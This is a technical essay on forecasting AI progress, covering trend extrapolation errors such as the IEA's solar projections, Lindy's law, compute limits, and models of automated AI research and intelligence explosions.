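*A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* describes how, in the later projections, the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay at about that level. Total capacity rises in a straight line when the world adds the same amount every year, so each new edition in effect put the inflection point in the present. If annual installations grow by 30% a year, a flat projection will be too low by a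 factor of 3.7 after five years, even if it starts from the latest figure.

pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the main scenario in the IEA's outlook that year had annual solar additions declining to 90 GW by 2035. The world added more than 300 GW in 2023. The IEA calls these projections scenarios, not forecasts, because they assume only the policies that governments have adopted or announced, but governments kept adopting new ones. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* reports that by 2022 the IEA had raised its forecast of growth in all renewables by 76% in two years. The IEA attributed the latest increase to new policies and worries about energy security.

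According to pv magazine, a study of all the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of renewable growth, especially solar, were far too low.

The United Nations has made the same mistake with falling curves, according to Astral Codex Ten. In countries where birth rates were declining steadily, the UN repeatedly projected that the decline would start to slow right away, but it continued. Birth rates can't fall forever, and South Korea's may have levelled off in 2025, but Colombia's and Chile's were still declining.

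Forecasts of AI benchmarks have a more mixed record. *AI in 2030* extrapolates inputs such as training compute and investment as exponentials. For benchmarks, Epoch AI fitted a sigmoid to the best score so far over time, on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect score. Using the maximum score as the ceiling removes the parameter that is hardest to estimate and leaves mainly the date to predict. The fits predicted that SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, would be solved in 2026, and that FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be solved as early as 2027. Todd reports that models reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, slightly ahead of even that date.

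A benchmark's maximum score is not always known. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches human experts, Epoch AI set the ceiling at 1.5, the low end of the estimates, while another estimate averages 1.82. The leading score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, which is 75% of the first ceiling and 62% of the second.

People who forecast by judgement have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the results at the end of 2025:

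| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some forecasters expected SWE-bench Verified to be nearly saturated by the end of the year, arguing that scores rise quickly on the steep part of an S-curve. They were right about the shape of the curve but overestimated how fast scores would rise. The forecasters' largest error was underestimating the combined annual revenue of three leading AI companies, which was $30.4 billion rather than the $16 billion they expected. Revenue helps pay for compute, so a forecaster who underestimates it will tend to expect inputs such as compute to run out too soon.

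In August 2025, as a member of a forecasting panel, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% nine months later. Todd was right that the score would approach 100%, but he underestimated how quickly. On the log-odds scale, his two forecasts imply a rise of 4.2 over three or four years. The actual scores rose by 3.2 in nine months, which is three to four times as fast.

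He gives two reasons. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often set his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one in case the faster pace did not last. He also misread low scores, where a gain of a few percentage points can be large in log-odds. Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71, nearly as much as going from 10% to 20% (0.81) and far more than going from 10% to 12% (0.2).

### How long an unexplained trend should last

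In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that forecasters who can't explain a trend should by default expect it to last about as long again as it already has. He calls this rule Lindy's Law. He counts the present era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old at the time.

The calculation treats the present as equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. The trend will end within two years if the seven years so far are more than 7/9 of its total length, and the chance of that is

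$$1 - \frac{7}{7+2} = \frac{2}{9} \approx 22\%$$

A trend of age $t$ lasts at least $s$ more years with probability $t/(t+s)$. For AI, this gives an even chance of at least seven more years. Seven years is the median; the mean is infinite under this formula because the probability of very long durations falls too slowly. The 95% range runs from about two months to 273 years.

A forecast that wide is no use for planning, but it is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure, without a model, that growth is about to stop. Alexander, who uses it this way, accepts that understanding the process is better, but asks people who predict a plateau to produce a model or explain why they reject the default. His 22% covers any change in the trend's shape, including an acceleration, so the chance of a slowdown within two years would be lower.

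The answer depends heavily on the starting date:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, first conference on AI | 70 years | 3% |
| 2010, rapid growth of training compute | 16 years | 11% |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, faster progress on benchmarks | 2 years | 50% |

All four dates are defensible because they describe different trends. A forecaster can use an early date to judge whether AI will keep improving at all, but needs the latest one to judge whether the pace of the last two years will continue.

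A good reason for the rule comes from Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*. Suppose that a trend has the same risk of ending every year, but nobody knows how large that risk is. Each year that it survives is evidence that the risk is small, so the expected remaining life grows with age. If every level of risk $\lambda$ was equally plausible at the start, the chance of $s$ more years is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(t+s)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda} = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

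which is Alexander's formula. The effect comes entirely from ignorance of the risk. A forecaster who knew the risk would learn nothing from the trend's age.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, makes a related objection to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had applied the same formula to nations, newspapers and the human species. Caves shows that the formula can predict how much longer something will last from its age only when nothing is known about how long such things last. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs owned by people in his physics department and picked the six that were over ten years old. The formula gave each an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered Gott two-to-one odds on $1,000 per dog that it would not, and Gott declined. By 2008 all six had died, well before reaching twice their 1999 ages.

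Similarly, the airspeed record had been rising for about 70 years by 1976, so the formula would have given the rise a 1% chance of ending within a year. Nobody has broken the record since. Alexander himself points out that engineers and economists could have foreseen this limit.

Forecasters know more about AI than they would about a black box, especially about its inputs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Under Alexander's formula, that trend has an even chance of lasting another 16 years. At 4.5-fold a year, one training run would then use 28 billion times as much compute as today's. Even if compute per dollar improved 1.5-fold every year, the run would cost 43 million times as much. No economy could pay for it, so this trend will end much sooner than its age suggests.

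### When the inputs stop growing

Extending an exponential past the limits of its inputs is the opposite of the IEA's mistake, and the error can be just as large. The airspeed record grew by 4.3% a year between 1939 and 1976. If that growth had continued, the record would now be about 28,000 km/h, eight times the real figure.

Epoch AI's figures imply one limit on training compute. In 2025 a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips while it was running. That capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year, and the compute per run four- to fivefold. At those rates, a single run would need every such chip in the world within five to seven years. Longer runs would delay that point a little, but once it was reached, training compute could grow no faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI expects exponential growth to continue until 2030 and lists a change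 in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power among the most likely reasons for it to end earlier.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's trend. In their model, the time horizon $h$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, $A$. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which use compute $E$, and improvements may get harder to find as $A$ rises:

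$$h = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}\,E^{\lambda}$$

When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, $A$ soon grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate $g$, the growth rate of the horizon is

$$g_h = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Their estimates are about 0.45 for $\gamma$ and 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, which makes the horizon's growth rate about 0.9 times that of compute. If growth in compute halves, so does growth in the horizon.

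This conclusion requires $\gamma$ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it has stayed constant because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They also compared large and small models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

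For future compute they used OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030 and assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They compare the resulting dates with a simple continuation of METR's trend:

| Milestone | Delay from the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
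| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. If the doubling time lengthened from 7 months to 14, a milestone that needed two more doublings after the change would come 14 months late, and a milestone that needed eight more would come 56 months late. The last row allows $\gamma$ to fall as compute grows, which fits the two families slightly better. Letting $\gamma$ fall turns a modest delay into a long one, although the curves with and without this change fit the existing models almost equally well.

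The direction of the result is more reliable than its dates. The model assumes that compute is the only bottleneck on algorithmic progress, so it rules out the possibility that AI researchers could rapidly accelerate progress on a fixed stock of chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving compute growth still slows the horizon's growth by about 45%.

Time horizons have also grown faster than the projection's starting trend. From GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, doubling every seven months would lead to 40 hours, a working week, around the start of 2028, but the newest models can already finish tasks that long. Compute may have grown faster than before, or something else may have contributed. The projected slowdown remains untested because it isn't due until about 2028.

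### Counting systems and papers

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, tried to date the levelling-off of AI as a whole. Their main data are the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023, and they used the number of AI papers on a preprint server since 2008 as a check. They fitted the count of systems with a sum of logistic curves, one for each of three waves of AI:

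$$N(t) = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{a_i}{1 + e^{-(t - m_i)/w_i}}$$

Here $a_0$ is a starting value, $a_i$ the number of systems that wave $i$ eventually adds, $m_i$ its midpoint and $w_i$ a measure of its duration. The waves add 15, 63 and 1,665 systems, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. Jin and colleagues conclude that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the present wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 if no fundamental innovation emerges. The count of papers also gives a midpoint in 2024.

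The fit is extremely close ($R^2$ = 0.9996), but cumulative counts are easy to fit because they never fall. A log-periodic power law, a quite different formula, had an $R^2$ of 0.9995. The data also end with the third wave at only 42% of its fitted ceiling, before its midpoint, and a logistic curve's ceiling is very hard to estimate that early.

The study's own parameters show how uncertain the ceiling is. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from academia, from industry and from collaborations between the two:

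| Source of systems | Fitted number by 2023 | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 261 | 346 |
| Industry | 331 | 620 |
| Collaborations | 175 | 289 |
| Sum of the three | about 770 | 1,255 |
| All systems, fitted together | about 770 | 1,743 |

The parts sum to the total in 2023, but the total's ceiling is 39% higher than the sum of the parts' ceilings.

Counts like these can show when the number of new systems or papers per year stops rising, and they show that industry overtook academia during the third wave. But they measure activity, not capability, because a minor system and GPT-5 each add one to the total. If a few companies put more money into fewer, better models, the count would level off while AI improved faster than before.

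The forecast also assumes that no fourth wave begins. In the fitted curves, each wave started before the previous one had ended, so a fourth could already be under way but still be too small to affect the count. Jin and colleagues treat large language models as an extension of the third wave rather than a new one. The ceiling depends on this judgement, which a count of systems cannot test.

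## From capability to the share of AI research that is automated

Forecasters fitted the curves discussed so far to data, such as records of training runs, time horizons or counts of AI systems. Models of automated research also use a saturating curve to relate AI capability to the share of research tasks AI can do without a person. That share was close to zero until about 2025, so forecasters have almost no data to fit and must assume most of the curve's shape.

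The simplest version comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026. His model has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model it builds on has 33.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa makes the automated share $f$ a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E_{1/2}/E)^{v}}$$

$E$ is effective compute, the product of physical compute $C$ and software efficiency $S$. $E_{1/2}$ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent $v$ sets how quickly capability turns into automation. Effective compute must grow by a factor of $e^{1/v}$ to raise the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 73%, so a larger $1/v$ means slower automation.

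People do only the tasks that AI can't, so research labour speeds up by the factor $1/(1-f)$ introduced earlier, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. The formula assumes that AI's tasks take almost no time. If AI did them only ten times as fast as people, a 99% share would give a speedup of about 9 instead of 100.

Faster research then improves the software:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

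Here $L$ is the number of human researchers, $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much extra labour and compute contribute, respectively, and $\beta$ sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Kwa's values for $\alpha$ are between about 0.1 and 0.35, so a hundredfold speedup of labour multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5.

Combining the logistic with Amdahl's law gives

$$\frac{1}{1-f} = 1 + \left(\frac{E}{E_{1/2}}\right)^{v}$$

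The share levels off at 100%, but the speedup has no ceiling. This table shows how much effective compute each step requires, as a multiple of $E_{1/2}$:

| Automated share | Speedup of labour | Compute needed if 1/v = 1.5 | Compute needed if 1/v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 73% | 3.7 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 729 |
| 99% | 100 | 985 | 970,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1 billion |

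At the start of Kwa's forecast, software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so their product grows 13-fold. At that rate, the automated share takes 2.7 years to rise from 50% to 99% if $1/v$ is 1.5 and 5.4 years if it is 3, not counting any feedback from faster research. The step from 90% to 99% takes slightly more than half of that time.

Kwa drew most of his inputs from ranges, which he took from other models and from asking colleagues:

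| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Automated share in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, $1/v$ | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Labour's part in research, $\alpha/(\alpha+\zeta)$ | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined exponent, $\alpha+\zeta$ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Rising difficulty of improvements, $\beta$ | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | doubling every year until 2029, then growing 10% a year |
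| Compute | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slowing from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

His colleague David Rein would start the range for $1/v$ at 2.1 instead of 1.5.

The median simulation passes 99% automation in late 2032 (mid-2032 in another passage of the note). In most simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its present level by 2035. The automation date is most sensitive to $1/v$ and $\beta$. Setting $\beta$ to 0.9 moves the median to about 2034, while slower automation alone moves it into 2036 only if $1/v$ is above 3.6. A median later than 2036 would require both slow automation and a high $\beta$. The importance of labour in research has little effect, because automated labour and compute both grow quickly.

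A rough check shows that the median depends little on AI speeding up its own development. With $1/v$ and the starting share in the middle of their ranges, and growth held at 13-fold a year, the share reaches 99% in autumn 2031. Kwa's median is about a year later, so slower compute growth after 2029 and the rising difficulty of improving software more than offset the speedup from automation.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But he fixed the ceiling on the automated share of AI research at 100% in all his simulations. If the ceiling were 95%, none of them would reach 99% automation.

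### What the assumed ceiling does

The AI Futures Model uses a ceiling of 105% for its automation curve. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, the curve would approach it without ever reaching it, and people would always remain better at some important coding tasks. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the model, considers that unrealistic. Because the share of tasks automated cannot exceed 100%, the curve stops when it reaches that level.

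For a ceiling $A$ and a midpoint $E_m$, where the share is half of $A$, the formula becomes

$$f = \frac{A}{1 + (E_m/E)^{v}}$$

The next table gives the speedup under Amdahl's law for three ceilings, with $1/v$ set to 3:

| Effective compute (midpoint = 1) | Years at 13-fold growth | Ceiling 95% | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 105% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 27 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
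| 729 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 10 | 18 |
| 8,000 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 21 | no limit |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 17 | 101 | no limit |

At 8,000 times the midpoint, the curve with the 105% ceiling reaches full automation. The curve with the 100% ceiling reaches 95% automation, which gives a speedup of 21, more than a 95% ceiling ever allows. At the midpoint, however, the three speedups are within about 5% of 2, a difference too small for any survey or experiment to detect.

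### The AI Futures Model and its forecasts

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the automation of research into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, and the 105% ceiling applies only to this stage. Automated coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but someone still has to choose them and interpret the results, a skill the group calls research taste. The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself without them.

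The original version estimated how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to a length the forecasters judged sufficient to replace a coding staff. They also assumed that each doubling of the horizon could be easier than the last, because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Kwa found that changing the parameter for this assumption could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters themselves came to consider the method weak, partly because they didn't know what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

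In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

Their simplest uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. With a 100% ceiling, Kwa's formulas imply the same whenever effective compute grows exponentially, because the speedup minus one is a power of effective compute. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date for the Automated Coder is May 2028.

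A reader of the post objected to the threshold because a large speedup of people's work doesn't show that AI can work without them. The objection is correct under Amdahl's law with a 100% ceiling. At an uplift of 20, people still do 5% of the tasks, and the work would stop if the company dismissed them. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that coding automation becomes complete. Uplift at that point is 32 in the median case, rather than infinite, because the supply of AI labour is finite.

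The full model's coding module has three parameters: today's uplift, the shape of the automation curve, and the capability at which automation is complete. When the forecasters use uplift, they estimate its current level and growth rate and assume the curve's shape. The model then calculates when coding automation will be complete.

An example shows how much this date owes to the assumed ceiling. Suppose that AI does 50% of coding tasks today and that forecasters know exactly how fast the share is rising, at the rate in Kwa's model with $1/v$ at 3. Small changes in the steepness and midpoint make curves with different ceilings match both facts. At 13-fold growth a year, they complete at very different times:

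| Ceiling | Effective compute needed (today = 1) | Years to full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 110% | 3,400 | 3.2 |
| 105% | 17,000 | 3.8 |
| 101% | 1,200,000 | 5.5 |
| 100% | – | never |

The forecasters' own dates for an Automated Coder in August covered a wide range, even though they assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
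|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates had been getting earlier. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected even the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

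The main reason was a METR report on progress at Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In their August model, the chance of so large an acceleration by November was below 4% even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

Lifland and colleagues updated the forecast by keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In these simulations, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. They use combinations of parameters that the forecasters had thought improbable, so they may match the estimate for the wrong reasons. If the model's error was in the shape of a curve rather than in its parameters, all of the remaining simulations would still contain it. Simpler extrapolations gave later dates, from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm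 conclusion.

### What evidence could fix the ceiling

Kwa chose a logistic because it is simple and because its upper tail matches his intuition that, once AI does more than half the work, each further gain in capability automates a constant fraction of what is left. With $1/v$ at 3, every tenfold increase in effective compute removes 54% of the work that people still do.

Choosing a curve for its simplicity is only a convenience, and other simple curves also stay between 0 and 1. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI will affect the whole economy, uses a straight line against the logarithm of effective compute. The automated share stays at its starting value until compute reaches a threshold, then rises by the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase until it reaches 100%. The FLOP gap parameter sets the number of tenfold increases between the threshold and full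 automation. If the share started at 20% and the gap were four, each tenfold increase would add 20 points, and the last would raise the share from 80% to 100%. On Kwa's curve with $1/v$ at 3, a tenfold increase would raise it from 80% to only about 90%.

The intuition about the tail is more persuasive, but it can't show that the remaining work shrinks to zero. Some tasks may depend on an ability that isn't improving, and a company may choose to reserve others for people, such as approving a model's release. Either would put the ceiling on the automated share below 100%.

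Kwa suggests several ways to estimate the present share and how quickly it responds to capability. Researchers could run randomised trials of how much AI speeds up work, ask employees, or have judges rate the difficulty and success of tasks in records of real use. To find $v$, they could repeat these studies over time, or give older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones. These studies would help establish the middle of the curve, but the ceiling only becomes visible once the share gets close to it.

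Forecasters could begin to tell the ceilings apart once labour was working four to ten times as fast, by tracking the value of the speedup minus one. As effective compute rises from 27 to 729 times the midpoint in the earlier table, this value grows 2.4-fold if the ceiling is 95%, 3-fold if it is 100%, and 4.6-fold if it is 105%. Forecasters would need to be able to measure both the speedup and the growth of effective compute.

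Present measurements of uplift are too inconsistent to give a reliable estimate of the share of AI research that is automated. In August, Lifland and colleagues considered evidence that included a METR study, which found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, and a survey of Anthropic's employees, which gave an average uplift of 4. The METR figure is probably an underestimate because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, while the forecasters suspected that the survey figure was too high. Under Amdahl's law, these figures correspond to automated shares from 4% to 75%.

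Tracking individual tasks would provide more direct evidence. If people kept doing the same kinds of work through several generations of models while all the other work was automated, the share of staff time spent on those kinds of work would estimate how far the ceiling is below 100%. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only totals.

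### Deriving automation from task lengths

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) replaces the assumed logistic with a curve derived from how long research tasks take. It assumes that a model with time horizon $h$ can do all tasks that take a person less time than $h$ and none that take longer. The automated share is then the fraction of all working hours spent on tasks shorter than $h$.

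He also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than $h$ falls as a power of $h$. With $c$ a constant, the share left to people is

$$1 - f = c\,h^{-k}$$

Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates the same fraction of the remaining work, so automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. Tadepalli estimates $k$ at 1.31, which makes the fraction 60% per doubling. Kwa's intuition about the tail is the same, but it uses effective compute instead of the time horizon.

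At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, the share of AI research left to people shrinks 12.5-fold a year, and AI's share rises from 50% to 99% in about a year and a half. In Kwa's model, the same rise takes 2.7 years with fast automation and 5.4 years with slow automation.

The estimate of $k$ comes from 96 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite whose lengths METR measured by timing people. It excludes tasks with only estimated times and a set of software actions that take less than a minute. The fit starts at four hours, but only 15 of the 96 tasks take longer than that, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour lowers $k$ to 0.52. Each doubling would then automate 30% of the remaining work, and going from 50% to 99% automation would take nearly four years.

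METR chose these tasks to test AI, not to represent a researcher's week. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours in the sample. If real research had the same mix of task lengths, a model with a 40-hour horizon would already do about 96% of the work. This is far from what happens in practice. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October. Tadepalli avoids the most obvious error by using only the rate at which the remaining share shrinks, not its level, but that rate still depends on the same tasks.

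He mainly asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, a scenario he calls a software intelligence explosion. He separates capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Earlier models combined the two into one quantity, which implied that enough first-year computer science students could replace an outstanding researcher.

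The separation exposes two limits on the speedup. If AI can do only a share $f$ of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output by more than a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others. If $\sigma$ is zero, no such substitution is possible and the formula is Amdahl's law. Kwa made that assumption deliberately, to be conservative. The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution, equivalent to a $\sigma$ of one third, and Tadepalli uses 0.61:

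| Automated share | No substitution | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 370 |
| 95% | 20 | 89 | 2,200 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 130,000 |

A 95% ceiling is a severe restriction in the first column but a loose one in the last. No direct estimate of $\sigma$ for AI research exists, and Tadepalli took his value from Epoch AI's model of the economy.

The supply of AI labour sets the other limit. If a company's AI systems do nine times as much work as its human staff, research can go at most ten times as fast as with the staff alone, whatever share of tasks the AI can do. Automating more tasks only divides the same compute among more of them. Kwa's model omits this limit by assuming that AI labour is never the bottleneck.

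An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty of research. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research effort that has to exceed 1. The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by that of research staff, both in logarithmic units per year:

$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} = 1.07$$

The return for capability starts from the growth of time horizons, 1.93, and counts only the 46% of it that he attributes to better software, because compute is fixed. Multiplying by $k$ converts horizons into automated work, and dividing by $1-\sigma$ allows for substitution:

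$$r_C = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1 - 0.61) \times 0.86} \approx 3.5$$

Both central estimates pass, though efficiency only narrowly. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs from their ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how far published estimates disagree. Efficiency gave the lower return in 80% of the draws. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. The four estimates he combined for efficiency's growth rate range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year.

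The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could slow or prevent an explosion. It also treats AI that is better than any person at choosing research directions as merely more efficient, although in the AI Futures Model that skill drives most of the later acceleration. Finally, the growth rates come from different periods. Staff growth is measured since late 2022, while the main estimate of efficiency covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

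In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen without complete automation, as long as the human share of the work shrinks fast enough for output to keep accelerating. Any ceiling on automation below 100% would rule out an explosion. If the human share stopped shrinking at 1%, the first limit would stop rising at 130,000 times the output of the human staff alone, and progress would eventually slow as further improvements became harder to find.

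## From automated research to shorter development cycles

Faster research shortens a development cycle only in proportion to the time that research takes up. Suppose that a company needs 24 weeks to produce each new model: 14 weeks of research, then 10 weeks of training and testing. If AI makes the research $s$ times as fast and changes nothing else, the length of the cycle in weeks is

$$T = 10 + \frac{14}{s}$$

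| Speed of research | Weeks of research | Length of cycle | Models per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 24 weeks | 2.2 |
| 2 | 7 | 17 weeks | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 11.4 weeks | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 10.1 weeks | 5.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 10 weeks | 5.2 |

Doubling the speed of research shortens the development cycle by seven weeks, while going from a tenfold speedup to an infinite one saves only 1.4 weeks. Amdahl's law applies here to weeks of development time, as it did earlier to tasks.

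Research as a whole also speeds up less than the labour that goes into it. Suppose researchers spend 8 of the 14 weeks waiting for experiments to finish on the company's chips, and the other 6 planning, coding and interpreting results. Making their labour ten times as fast cuts the 6 weeks to 0.6 but leaves the 8 unchanged. Research is then only 1.6 times as fast, and the cycle takes 18.6 weeks instead of the 11.4 it would take if all research were ten times as fast. In such a company, even a very high automated share would have a modest effect on the date of the next model.

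### Shorter cycles and larger gains

Forecasts often conflate a shorter development cycle with a larger gain per cycle. A company whose research runs twice as fast could finish a model every 17 weeks, with the usual amount of research behind each. It could also keep its 24-week cycle and put twice as much research into each model. If progress is proportional to research, the shorter cycle raises annual progress by 41%, while keeping the 24-week cycle doubles it. With research ten times as fast, annual progress rises 2.1-fold if the company shortens the cycle and tenfold if it does not. Cycle length is therefore a poor guide to the pace of progress.

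Cycle length matters more for feedback, because a model can't help with research until the company has trained it. Suppose each model lets the company build the next one in half the time. Cycles of 24, 12, 6 and 3 weeks, and so on, add up to 48 weeks, so in principle an infinite number of models would arrive within a year. If no cycle can be shorter than 10 weeks, only three models arrive by week 48. For this reason, Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when cycles can't get any shorter.

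Developers can also shorten training, but they give up the capability a longer run would have added. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson identify two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion: training runs take months, and a fixed supply of compute limits how many experiments can run at once. They point out that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so both could get steadily faster. But a company can't use the same efficiency gain both to shorten training and to make the model more capable. If training takes 8 weeks, a fourfold gain lets the company train an equally good model in 2 weeks, or a model with four times the effective compute in 8.

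### Labour, compute and the difficulty of new ideas

Two quantities largely determine how much faster progress can get. One is how far research depends on compute for experiments as against labour. The other is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combine them in one formula:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} \propto \left(L^{\alpha}\,C^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\lambda} S^{1-\beta}$$

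The formula has the same form as Kwa's. $S$ is software efficiency, $L$ is research labour, $C$ is experimental compute and $\beta$ represents the rising difficulty of improvements. Here $\alpha$ is labour's share in research and $\lambda$ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, so Kwa's labour exponent corresponds to $\lambda\alpha$.

Once AI does all the research, more efficient software means that the same chips can run more AI researchers, so $L$ grows in proportion to $S$. With compute held fixed, each doubling of software efficiency then multiplies the time needed for the next by $2^{\beta-\lambda\alpha}$. Whether progress speeds up depends on the ratio

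$$r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

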